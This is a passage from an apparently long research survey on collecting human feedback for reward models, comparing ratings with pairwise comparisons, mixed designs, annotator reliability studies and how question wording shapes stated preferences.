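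The guarantee covers a candidate's lead over another, so the candidate's own score can still fall after a win. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens in programs that calculate scores from a candidate's features. Suppose a score is a learned weight times the amount of some feature, and A has one unit of it while B has two. If A beats B, the program lowers the weight, so A's score falls and B's falls twice as far. The same can happen in SCoRa, which can also calculate scores from features.

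### When does mixing help?

The tests of SCoRa used 100 imaginary candidates with known scores, and the model's own formulas generated the answers. When the program picked its queries at random and a rating cost the same as a comparison, mixing the two brought no benefit. Ratings alone, comparisons alone and an equal split recovered the scores about equally well, though comparisons alone did slightly better.

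Fageot and colleagues then changed the conditions so that a few candidates were far better than the rest, errors about the best candidates counted most, and each comparison used three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating. The program collected ratings first, then used them to focus the comparisons on candidates that looked good. Under these conditions, a mixture of ratings and comparisons did best. In the most striking case, the correlation with the true scores, weighted towards the top candidates, was about 0.6 with either form alone and over 0.9 with both. Spending anywhere from 10% to 90% of the budget on comparisons worked about equally well.

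This result depends heavily on the set-up. The budget in that case was large enough for 1,000 ratings of every candidate. The runs with comparisons alone had no ratings to guide the choice of pairs, so they drew pairs at random, and part of the mixture's advantage may come from choosing pairs better. The assumed costs are also open to doubt. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) cites experiments in which people spent 60% less time on comparisons than on direct ratings. If comparisons cost less than ratings, the argument for starting with ratings is much weaker.

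### Choosing the best few from many

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, studied the related problem of choosing the best *k* of many candidates on a small budget. Their model also treats a thumbs up or down as a comparison with a threshold, and it lets ratings and comparisons differ in accuracy and cost. At the start, a random comparison may well pair two poor candidates, and knowing which is worse doesn't help. A rating of either would at least suggest dropping it. Near the end, only comparisons can separate the remaining candidates.

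Ratings and comparisons also interact. Suppose A beats B, C beats D, and then B beats C. The last result raises the estimates for B and for A, which beat B, and lowers those for C and for D, which lost to C. The four scores are now linked, so a later thumbs up for B raises all of them. In a simplified calculation where each comparison ties two scores together as strongly as the starting assumptions hold each one in place, moving B by 1 moves A by 0.5, C by 0.4 and D by 0.2. Without the comparisons, rating B would change only B. After a more complicated series of comparisons, rating B can reverse the estimated order of two other candidates.

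To decide what to ask next, Goldberger and Rudi measured how much a developer could still lose by choosing the wrong candidates. They set a cutoff between the chosen candidates and the rest, then added up how far each chosen candidate falls below it and how far each rejected candidate lies above it. Suppose the true scores of A, B, C and D are 5, 4, 3 and 1, and a developer who wants the best two picks A and C. With a cutoff of 3.5, C is 0.5 below and B is 0.5 above, so the total is 1, which is what the developer loses by taking C instead of B. During the search the true scores are unknown, so the program uses the expected total and looks for the query that reduces it most per unit of cost.

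Goldberger and Rudi's first version had a flaw that they call a trap. Ratings, unlike comparisons, contain information about the candidates' average quality. Learning the average makes every score less uncertain relative to a fixed cutoff, so the expected total falls and ratings look useful. But if all four scores are 2 points higher than expected, A and B are still the best two, so the program was spending money on information that could not affect the choice.

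The solution was a cutoff that moves with the scores:

$$a = q + \sum_i b_i\,(s_i - \mu_i)$$

Here *q* is the expected cutoff, $\mu_i$ is the current estimate of candidate *i*'s score, and the weights $b_i$ add up to 1. If every score is 2 points higher than expected, the cutoff also rises by 2, so learning the average no longer counts as progress. The candidates most likely to be near the cutoff get the largest weights.

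Goldberger and Rudi's tests were all simulations, with 10 to 160 candidates and a budget large enough for four ratings per candidate. Ratings were right 75% of the time and comparisons 85%, and a comparison used as much of the budget as two or three ratings. In the case they show in detail, the program used the first half of the budget mostly for ratings, which it spread almost evenly at first and then concentrated on the better candidates. In the second half, it gradually shifted to comparisons, mainly between candidates near the cutoff.

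Using only ratings produced losses 1.3 to 16 times as large as those of the mixture. Using only comparisons did about as well as the mixture when each comparison used as much of the budget as two ratings. When each used as much as three, the losses from comparisons alone grew by 57–167%. The mixture's losses grew less, by 43–88%, because the program could switch to ratings. So the value of mixing again depends on how much of the budget a comparison uses. Spending half the budget on ratings and half on comparisons also did fairly well. The flexible method beat this even split in 22 of 24 settings, but by 29% at most.

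### Learning from several kinds of feedback

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested a broader mixture of feedback on simulated robots and driving tasks. Besides ratings from 1 to 10 and pairwise comparisons, they used demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a score for a type of situation) and comparisons between descriptions. They trained a separate reward model on each type of feedback, in ten environments.

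A program simulated the annotators. To rate a clip, it divided the range of true scores into ten equal bands and reported which band the clip fell in. To compare two clips, it picked the one with the higher true score, skipping pairs that were nearly equal. These ratings are better than a person could give, because real annotators don't divide their scale into exactly equal steps. The researchers also ran versions with random errors added, but these didn't include the drifting standards or misunderstandings of real people.

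Other forms of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally worked best, but would be hard to collect from people. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions.

Combining all six forms gave mixed results. Metz and colleagues averaged the predictions of the six reward models, and in another version gave more weight to predictions with lower uncertainty. The combination matched the best single form for the simulated robot HalfCheetah, but for Walker2d it did no better than the average single form, and sometimes worse.

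Averaging may be the wrong way to combine separately trained reward models, because their scores can be on different scales. Baur and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, instead trained one reward model on comparisons, ratings, demonstrations and stop signals together. This clearly outperformed averaging in every environment where they compared the two. When comparisons, ratings or stop signals were noisier than assumed, the joint model kept at least 90% of its performance, while models trained on one type of feedback kept as little as 10%. But errors in the demonstrations cut the joint model's performance by half or more.

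The joint method usually had more feedback in total than the methods that used a single form. With equal amounts, mixing still matched or beat the best single form on the continuous control tasks. On small grid puzzles, using one informative form for all the feedback often worked better. This feedback was also simulated.

### What mixing costs

Mixed queries make more work for annotators. Wang and colleagues asked for five ratings of each reply, a comparison with six degrees of preference, and a written reason. Their reward model trained on the helpfulness ratings and then on the comparisons scored 93.7 on a standard test, less than one point above the best score with ratings alone, 93.0. The best score with comparisons alone was 92.7. The observers in the light-field study needed two sessions of 25 minutes each, and a special program had to prepare each person's comparisons from their ratings.

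Adding ratings also brings back the differences between strict and generous annotators, which comparisons avoid. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that these differences can remain large even after careful training. Suppose strict annotators rate reply A and generous ones rate reply B, while everybody who compares the two prefers A. Fitting the ratings and comparisons together pulls A's score down and B's up, making a correct result worse. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), which combines ratings and comparisons of video quality, includes a personal offset for each rater to prevent this. Estimating the offsets requires raters who have judged some of the same videos, or enough comparisons to link the videos they judged.

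How much weight each answer should get also depends on how noisy that form of feedback is. If ratings are only half as precise as the model assumes, a rating near the threshold carries a quarter of the assumed information, so the model gives it four times too much weight. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) recommends estimating the noise of each form from real answers instead of using a default. Its simulations and user study showed that this improves learning, and that overestimating people's consistency can seriously harm it.

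Underestimating how accurate people are can also do harm. In one of Goldberger and Rudi's simulations, ratings were right 85% of the time and comparisons 90%, but the program assumed 75% and 85%. Good candidates received more thumbs up than these figures implied, so the program's confidence in them rose too quickly and it started comparing them before it had rated enough of the others. Losses were 41% higher with 80 candidates, and 74% higher with 160, than when the program used the true accuracies. Most of the other wrong assumptions they tested did much less harm. Developers can set the noise levels from how often comparisons are right, how often ratings are right, and what share of candidates get a thumbs up. They can count the thumbs up directly, but measuring accuracy requires some candidates whose true quality is already known.

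## Do people compare more reliably than they rate?

The best mix of ratings and comparisons depends on how accurate each is. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons more consistent, but ratings seem to contain everything that comparisons do, and more. Someone who rates two replies 6 and 4 has also shown which one they prefer, so a developer can turn any set of ratings into an order but can't recover the ratings from that order.

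Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, describe this argument and reject it. It relies on the data processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that no calculation on data can add information about the thing being measured. The theorem is correct, but it applies only to comparisons calculated from ratings. If people compare two items without first rating each one, their comparisons are new data and may contain smaller errors.

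Thurstone's general law shows how that could happen. Suppose two replies truly differ by 1 point, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the two errors are independent, the error in the difference between the ratings has a standard deviation of √2, and the ratings put the replies in the right order 76% of the time. Now suppose the annotator sees both replies together, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5 because the same mood or misreading of the question affects both. The shared part of the errors cancels out in a comparison, so the standard deviation falls to 1 and the annotator is right 84% of the time. Seeing both replies could also add errors, such as a preference for the one on the left, so only experiments can show whether comparisons or ratings are more accurate.

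### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They recruited 100 workers for each of seven tasks and randomly assigned each worker either to give numbers or to compare pairs. In one task, some workers estimated how much of a box a circle filled, while others picked the larger of two circles. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, counting a tie as half an error.

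| Task | Error when comparing | Error when rating | Median time, comparing | Median time, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Product taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
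| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so for those two tasks the "error" is how often workers disagreed with one another.

Comparing did better on six of the seven tasks, but the advantage is clear only for circles and piano notes. The other differences are two to four points, and each version of those tasks had only a few hundred answers, so any one of them could be due to chance. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* pooled the data from all the tasks except circles and found that direct comparisons and converted ratings followed different distributions (p = 0.003). This refutes the assumption behind the argument from data processing, but it doesn't show which form is more accurate.

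Comparing saved workers time per item, but probably hardly any per answer. They finished the comparison versions in 44–73% of the time the rating versions took, but they probably gave half as many answers, since the numbers of responses suggest that each item appeared in only one pair. Ten photographs make five pairs, so workers took about 6 seconds per comparison and 7 seconds per age estimate. Piano notes took 13 seconds per answer either way, and taglines took longer to compare (50 seconds) than to rate (34 seconds).

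### How much more accurate must a comparison be?

A comparison records only the winner, so making fewer mistakes doesn't guarantee better scores. Shah and colleagues prove that, whether people compare or rate, the average squared error of the scores is proportional to *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of candidates and *n* is the number of answers, if the answers are spread evenly. The better choice therefore depends on how noisy each form is and how widely the true scores vary, not on the number of candidates. A developer can't use the theorem to work out how much less noisy comparisons must be to give better scores, because in the 2014 version the upper limit on the error from comparisons is at least 400,000 times the lower limit.

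A standard calculation gives a rough threshold for candidates of similar quality. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the error in the difference between two ratings, and σ the standard deviation of the error when a person compares directly. Seeing the size of a difference gives 1/*s*² units of information about the true gap. Seeing only the winner gives

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma^2} \approx \frac{0.64}{\sigma^2}$$

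With many candidates and equal numbers of answers, comparisons therefore produce better scores if σ is less than 0.8*s*, which means people's errors have to be more than 20% smaller when they compare than when they rate. Using a normal curve to convert the table's error rates into noise suggests that errors were about 39% smaller for circles and 34% smaller for piano notes, but only 15% smaller for ages and 12% for distances. These are crude estimates because the gaps between the items varied.

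Shah and colleagues also checked the final scores on three tasks. They repeatedly drew five workers from each group, estimated scores from their answers and compared these with the truth:

| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, rating |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 |

The result for distances is surprising, because comparisons were only slightly more accurate there and by the rough threshold should have lost. The pooled ratings barely followed the true order, with a rank correlation of 0.085, although individual workers had put 80% of pairs in the right order. A few wild guesses probably dominated the averages. Somebody who thinks two cities are 10,000 miles apart can ruin an average of five estimates, but in a comparison the same mistake affects only one vote. If so, comparisons did better here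 partly because they limit the effect of outliers, and a developer could get some of the same protection by taking the median of the ratings.

### Fifteen experts and 150 paintings

Guessing distances as a crowd worker is very different from judging quality as a specialist. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists in Chinese painting both rate and compare paintings. Each specialist judged 50 paintings from one category (flower-and-bird, landscape or figure painting) on brush technique, colour, composition, mood and overall quality. The specialists first rated every painting from 1 to 5. After a two-day break, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs, with ties allowed.

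The experts agreed more when they compared than when they rated. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when everybody produces the same ranking and close to 0 when the rankings have nothing in common. *W* was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. For a panel of five, these figures correspond to average correlations of 0.74 and 0.62 between two experts' rankings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and criterion. The experts also used the rating scale very differently. Their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and one expert gave an extreme score (1 or 5) in 10% of cases, while another gave one in 81%.

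The test favoured comparisons, however, because each painting received one rating per expert and criterion but appeared in about 24 comparisons, which let random slips average out. To remove this advantage, Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's ratings into wins, losses and ties for the same 612 pairs and checked how often the experts agreed on a single pair. The experts still agreed more when comparing. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings. All five experts gave the same answer on 42% of pairs when comparing and on 29% when rating.

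A second control used smaller panels. One expert's comparisons correlated at 0.860 with the full panel's ranking, against 0.791 for one expert's ratings. This control equalises the number of experts but not the number of judgements, since the single expert made 612 comparisons and only 50 ratings per criterion. Neither control accounts for the order of the two phases. The experts always rated first, so they already knew the paintings when they started comparing, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

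The comparisons took about 108 hours in total and the ratings about 7. That changes the practical conclusion. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability *R* of a panel of *k* people from the average correlation *r* between two of them:

$$R = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Five experts who compare (*r* = 0.74) reach a reliability of 0.93, while it takes nine experts who rate (*r* = 0.62) to reach the same level. Nine raters per category would need about 13 hours, roughly an eighth of the time the comparisons took. So although comparing was more reliable per expert, rating was much more reliable per hour. Fewer comparisons might have been enough, which would narrow this gap. When the researchers used an AI judge in place of the experts, its rankings had almost stopped changing well before 612 pairs.

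Zhao and colleagues recommend using both forms, comparisons to set the order and ratings to set the scale. For each category and criterion, they used as anchors three to six paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on. A program updated the scores after each comparison, as in chess ratings. After each full pass through the comparisons, it moved every anchor 15% of the way back towards the value that matched its rating. An S-shaped curve then converted all the scores to the scale from 1 to 5. Two statistical methods gave scores that differed by 0.16 points on average with anchors and by 0.28 without them. The scores evidently don't depend much on the method, but an error in the shared anchors would affect both methods.

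### Seeing two candidates or choosing between them

A comparison differs from a rating in two ways. The annotator sees both candidates together, and names a winner instead of giving a number. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) comes close to separating these two differences. Professional translators judged Chinese-to-English and English-to-German translations in three ways. In the first, they saw a single translation and marked every error with its type and severity, from which a program calculated a score. In the second, they marked errors the same way but saw two translations side by side. In the third and simplest, they saw two translations and said only which was better and whether it was much better.

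The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Language pair | Marking errors, one translation | Marking errors, side by side | Choosing, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Asking translators only to choose the better translation raised agreement very little. Having them mark errors with the two translations side by side raised it more, particularly for German, even though they were still scoring each translation. Much of the benefit seems to come from seeing both translations. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared an error, translators who saw them separately marked it consistently only 27% of the time, compared with 67.5% for those who saw them together. For German, the rates were 45% and 79%.

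These results are weaker than they look. The translators marked single translations in 2023 and did the side-by-side work in 2024, so other things may have changed in between. Song and colleagues write that the side-by-side formats did not significantly increase agreement among experts. They also found that agreement in both side-by-side formats was highest on the shortest passages, which suggests it may be lower when people compare long reports.

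Choosing still ranked the translation systems almost identically to marking errors in single translations, and Song and colleagues estimate that it costs about a third less. All five pairs of Chinese-to-English systems came out in the same order under all three methods. One of the five German pairs changed places, but the difference between those two systems was not significant when translators simply chose.

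### The same number of answers

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* provides the strongest result in favour of relative judgements, using best-worst choices among four items instead of pairs. Crowd workers judged how positive 3,207 English words and short phrases were. The researchers collected 20 ratings per term on a nine-point scale and the same total number of best-worst answers.

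*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* tests each method by whether its results can be reproduced, since nobody knows how positive a word "truly" is. The researchers split the answers at random into two halves, calculated scores from each half and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst choices and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst choices reached 0.95 with 30% as many answers. When workers rated the same term again, minutes or days later, they gave a different number 37% of the time. These changed ratings differed from the originals by 1.27 points on average.

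The gap was largest for complicated phrases. For positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst choices and 0.17 for ratings. These phrases are all mildly positive, so small errors are enough to change their order, and the correlation makes the ratings look worse than they are. But the same problem applies to the best-worst choices, and their correlation was still much higher.

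The same number of answers can take different amounts of work, though. Han and colleagues cite a ratio of 4.5 for sorting items into categories. If each best-worst question took 4.5 times as long as a rating, collecting 30% as many answers would take about 35% more time than the ratings. As with the paintings, relative judgements give better results per answer but may give worse results per hour of work.

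### Do ratings and comparisons contradict each other?

The studies so far ask which form is steadier. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked whether the two forms even lead to the same preferences, and their answer was mostly no. Thirteen crowd workers rated replies from a small language model, Alpaca-7B, on a scale from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the same replies in pairs. The researchers combined three people's answers in each form and converted the ratings into an order. Across 500 pairs, ratings and comparisons gave different results 59% of the time. (The paper's introduction says 58%, but it appears to have swapped the figures for people and for an AI judge.)

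That sounds as if the choice of form reverses most preferences. The breakdown is less dramatic:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both forms | 27.3% |
| Tie in both forms | 13.3% |
| Tie in one form, winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two forms gave different winners for only one pair in seven. In most of the disagreements, one form gave a tie and the other gave a winner, which can easily happen when two replies are similar. When both forms gave a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time.

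People also disagree when they all use the same form of feedback. Bansal and colleagues checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others, with half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time (40.6% full matches, plus half of the 45.0% where only one side had a tie). Switching from ratings to comparisons therefore produced about as much disagreement as switching from one annotator to another. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 63.1% comes from two panels of three, whose answers should be steadier than one person's. The form of feedback may well have its own effect, but we can't tell from this experiment how large it is.

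Both numbers are also close to chance. The half-credit rule would have given 56% if ratings and comparisons had been unrelated but had the same shares of ties and winners. All the replies came from the same model, and people rated about 80% of them above the midpoint of the scale, so many pairs were probably close in quality, and some annotators may have had no settled opinion. The 59% figure is therefore mainly evidence about close pairs and should not worry a developer who wants to tell good replies from bad ones.

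A further test by Bansal and colleagues supports this reading. They asked people to rate two replies while seeing both, and compared these ratings with those given to single replies. The results differed for 58% of 500 pairs, almost the same figure as before, even though both sets of judgements were now ratings. Either seeing the replies together matters as much as the form of the answer, as the translation study suggests, or much of the difference is noise. A second panel repeating the original ratings would have shown which explanation was right, but the experiment didn't include one.

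Bansal and colleagues also report that testing with ratings or comparisons favours models trained on the same kind of judgement. They trained one reward model on an AI judge's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 replies. When people compared the chosen replies with those of an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained one by 5.3, a substantial difference. When people rated the replies instead, the comparison-trained model gained 4.3 points and the rating-trained one 5.0. This 0.7-point difference is almost no evidence that ratings favour the rating-trained model, because with 553 prompts chance alone can easily move a win rate by two points.

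### Agreement is not accuracy

Apart from five of the tasks by Shah and colleagues, all these experiments measured whether people agree with one another or with themselves. People can agree and still be wrong, as when Anthropic's workers preferred replies with web links that didn't work. The painting study has a partial check, though it too relies on expert opinion. The experts had also discussed the paintings and sorted them into high, medium and low quality. Comparisons put 92% of sampled triplets in an order that matched these groups, and ratings put 86%.

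Comparing could even make people agree on the wrong thing. If two replies are equally good, any small difference can decide the choice, and a confident tone may sway everybody in the same direction. AI judges do behave like this. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took replies that an AI judge had rejected and made them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges changed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared replies and in 9% when they scored each reply separately. This doesn't show that people react in the same way, but if they did, a study that measured only agreement would not detect it.

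None of these experiments measured accuracy on long AI outputs, such as research reports, where the answer matters most for developers today. A suitable experiment would use pairs of reports in which the better one is already known, either because specialists have spent hours checking both or because the researchers have planted serious errors in one. In some pairs, the worse report should be better written. The researchers would randomly assign annotators to rate one report at a time, to rate two side by side, or to choose between two. The side-by-side ratings would separate the effect of seeing both reports from the effect of choosing. All annotators would get the same amount of paid time, and a second panel would repeat each condition to show how much people disagree when given the same task.

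The main result would be the number of pairs that people put in the right order per hour. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 75% and 80% accuracy, the researchers would need about 1,100 independently judged pairs in each condition. In the timings cited earlier, annotators needed seven minutes for two long replies. At that rate, each condition would take about 130 hours, not much more than the 108 hours that Zhao's experts spent comparing paintings.

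## Does the way of asking change the answer?

Measuring an answer's accuracy only makes sense if the annotator already has a preference for the answer to reveal. Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model both assume this, treating each answer as a noisy reading of a fixed value that averaging enough answers recovers. Many psychologists think people often construct a preference only when asked for it, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate". If the question helps to produce the answer, asking more people the same question won't remove its influence.

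The disagreement between ratings and comparisons described in the previous section fits either view, because noise alone could explain most of it. Experiments that keep the candidates the same and change only the question are more informative.

### Two models of how people judge a clip

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments with clips from a simple delivery game. Suppose a van is five moves from its destination. The van loses 1 point for each move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for arriving. In clip A, it drives three moves away from the destination and picks up two coins. In clip B, it drives three moves straight towards the destination. There are no other coins.

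| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Points collected so far | −1 | −3 |
| Most it can still earn | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Best possible final score | 41 | 45 |
| Regret (shortfall from the best possible 45) | 4 | 0 |

The partial return model assumes that people compare the points collected so far. The regret model assumes that they compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible play. Both put their quantity into the Bradley–Terry formula:

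$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\text{points}_A - \text{points}_B) \qquad P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\text{regret}_B - \text{regret}_A)$$

With partial return, clip A wins σ(2), or 88% of the time. With regret, it wins σ(−4), or 2%.

Christiano and colleagues assumed partial return in their 2017 experiments. If people judge by regret and choose clip B, a system that assumes partial return will infer that something in clip B earned more points, and may learn to reward driving towards the destination in itself. The annotators who rewarded any progress towards passing a car in Enduro seem to have judged more by what was likely to happen next than by the points scored in the clip.

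A third model, change in expected return, is useful when chance affects the result, because a good decision can then end badly. The regret model treats buying a lottery ticket as a bad decision even if the ticket wins. The change-in-expected-return model counts both the decision and the winnings.

### Three ways to influence the answers

Participants learned how many points everything in the game was worth and drove the van themselves before they judged any clips. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then randomly assigned them to groups that learned the same goal but judged the clips under different conditions. They tried three interventions:

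- **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed each clip's points so far or its regret, without telling people to use them. This tests how easily people can be influenced, but a developer who could calculate these numbers wouldn't need annotators.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities, then practised choosing clips by it, with feedback. In a follow-up, they trained on the delivery game but judged clips from a space game with different points.
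- **Rewording.** The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" One alternative asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" and the other which reflected "better decision-making".

The table shows how often people picked the clip that the intended model ranks higher.

| Intervention | Intended model | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
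| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then judging a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Without any intervention, people's choices matched regret better than partial return every time. Asking about "immediate outcomes" moved their choices about 10 points towards partial return. Asking about "decision-making" had no clear effect, perhaps because people already judged that way. Training in regret didn't carry over to the new game, and people who received it had more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to count points.

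The effect of a new wording is also hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to judge paths by the change in expected return. Choices matched that model only slightly more often (69.4% against 67.8%). The wording instead moved people significantly towards judging by regret, according to a statistical measure of fit.

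The researchers also trained systems on the answers, using a learning method that assumed the intended model. In most conditions, the influenced answers led to near-perfect play more often than the uninfluenced ones. The main exception was training in partial return. Few clips in that experiment showed the van reaching its destination early, and adding 50 artificial comparisons of this kind improved the results.

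These experiments have some serious weaknesses. The training and rewording groups had only nine or ten people each, and the statistical tests treated every answer as independent, so the results look more certain than they are. The researchers excluded 33 of the 60 participants in the rewording experiment, mostly because of strict checks on whether people understood the game. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the partial return group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training. The trained groups also answered a different question. The partial return group had to say which path had "the highest score so far", which meant working out a sum rather than stating a preference.

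The change in wording still moved choices in one direction, which random noise doesn't explain well. Even so, the participants may have had preferences. They all knew what the van was supposed to achieve, and "Which path do you prefer?" can reasonably refer to the result so far or to the quality of the driving.

### Does inconsistency mean there is no preference?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the stronger claim that many answers reflect no preference. They place answers on a range from non-attitudes, which people give only because somebody asked, through constructed preferences, which depend on what the person notices at the time, to genuine preferences, which remain stable. They treat measurement failures, such as misunderstanding the scale, as a separate category.

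Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests: asking the same question later, asking it in different words, changing the order of the candidates, and checking whether a person's answers on related items are consistent. In PRISM, one annotator saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude. Another annotator gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers call this a constructed preference, because the answer could seem balanced or evasive.

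The researchers classified 44 cases in which an annotator's ratings of the same reply differed by at least 15 points, and counted 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These figures don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings. They also decided whether anybody could plausibly have a preference about the reply, which helps explain why they classified every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude.

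A real preference can also produce inconsistent answers. If a person picks the better reply with probability *p* each time, the chance of giving the same answer twice is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The two replies about South Africa have scores of 1 and 0, so *p* is 0.73 and the chance that a person asked twice gives the same answer is only 61%. If the scores differed by 2, that chance would be 79%. Someone who answers at random repeats their choice 50% of the time, but so does an attentive person who finds the two replies equally good.

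In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot replies twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. If all the pairs were equally difficult and nobody declared a tie, this would mean that people chose their usual favourite 80% of the time. Answers of "slightly better" changed so often that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test their models. Noise would produce this pattern, because it reverses small preferences more easily than large ones.

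Averages can help to separate noise from the influence of wording. Ghafouri and colleagues examined ratings from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which annotators in the United States rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent:

| Subject of both prompts | Average, first wording | Average, second wording | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
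|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

For the app, many people changed their ratings a lot, but the changes almost cancelled out, as random errors would. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points, so the wording seems to have shifted people's ratings in the same direction. However, the first reactor prompt mentions "ignoring alarms" and the second asks how to maximise power, so some annotators may have seen a real difference between them. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

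### The 18.6% of labels that flipped

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent annotators from *PluriHarms* flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated panels of five annotators and took each panel's majority verdict, using 50 on the rating scale to divide harmless from harmful. This matters to developers because real panels often have so few annotators.

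The measure of inconsistency in this test did not involve repeated questions. It compared the spread of a person's ratings within one theme, such as privacy, with the spread of that person's ratings in general:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance for a random set of the person's ratings}}$$

Suppose one annotator gives 80 to every prompt about school records. Another gives 10 to a question about how schools store grades and 90 to a request for pupils' personal details. The second annotator looks less consistent but may have thought more carefully about each prompt.

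The more consistent half of the annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements are biased towards leniency. But some people may condemn whole topics, which makes them look both strict and consistent, while others judge case by case. If so, removing the "inconsistent" group would exclude people with a different outlook. Politics, religion and other personal traits explained very little of the inconsistency, which counts somewhat against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

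The headline numbers are also easy to misread. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so if the halves are equal, dropping one would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. An appendix reports that 17 prompts changed label with only the consistent annotators and 11 with only the inconsistent ones, but it doesn't explain how these counts produce 18.6%. If the percentage combines them, removing the inconsistent annotators flipped fewer than 18.6% of the labels. Removing a random half for comparison would have shown how many labels flip by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

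People can also be mistaken about their own answers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot replies and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected reply as the chosen one, and people failed to object in 91% of them. Some praised features found only in the reply they had rejected. So people's explanations are poor evidence of why they chose something. But the experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because Wu didn't ask people to choose again, and some explanations still described the reply they had really picked.

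### Rising standards among Arena voters

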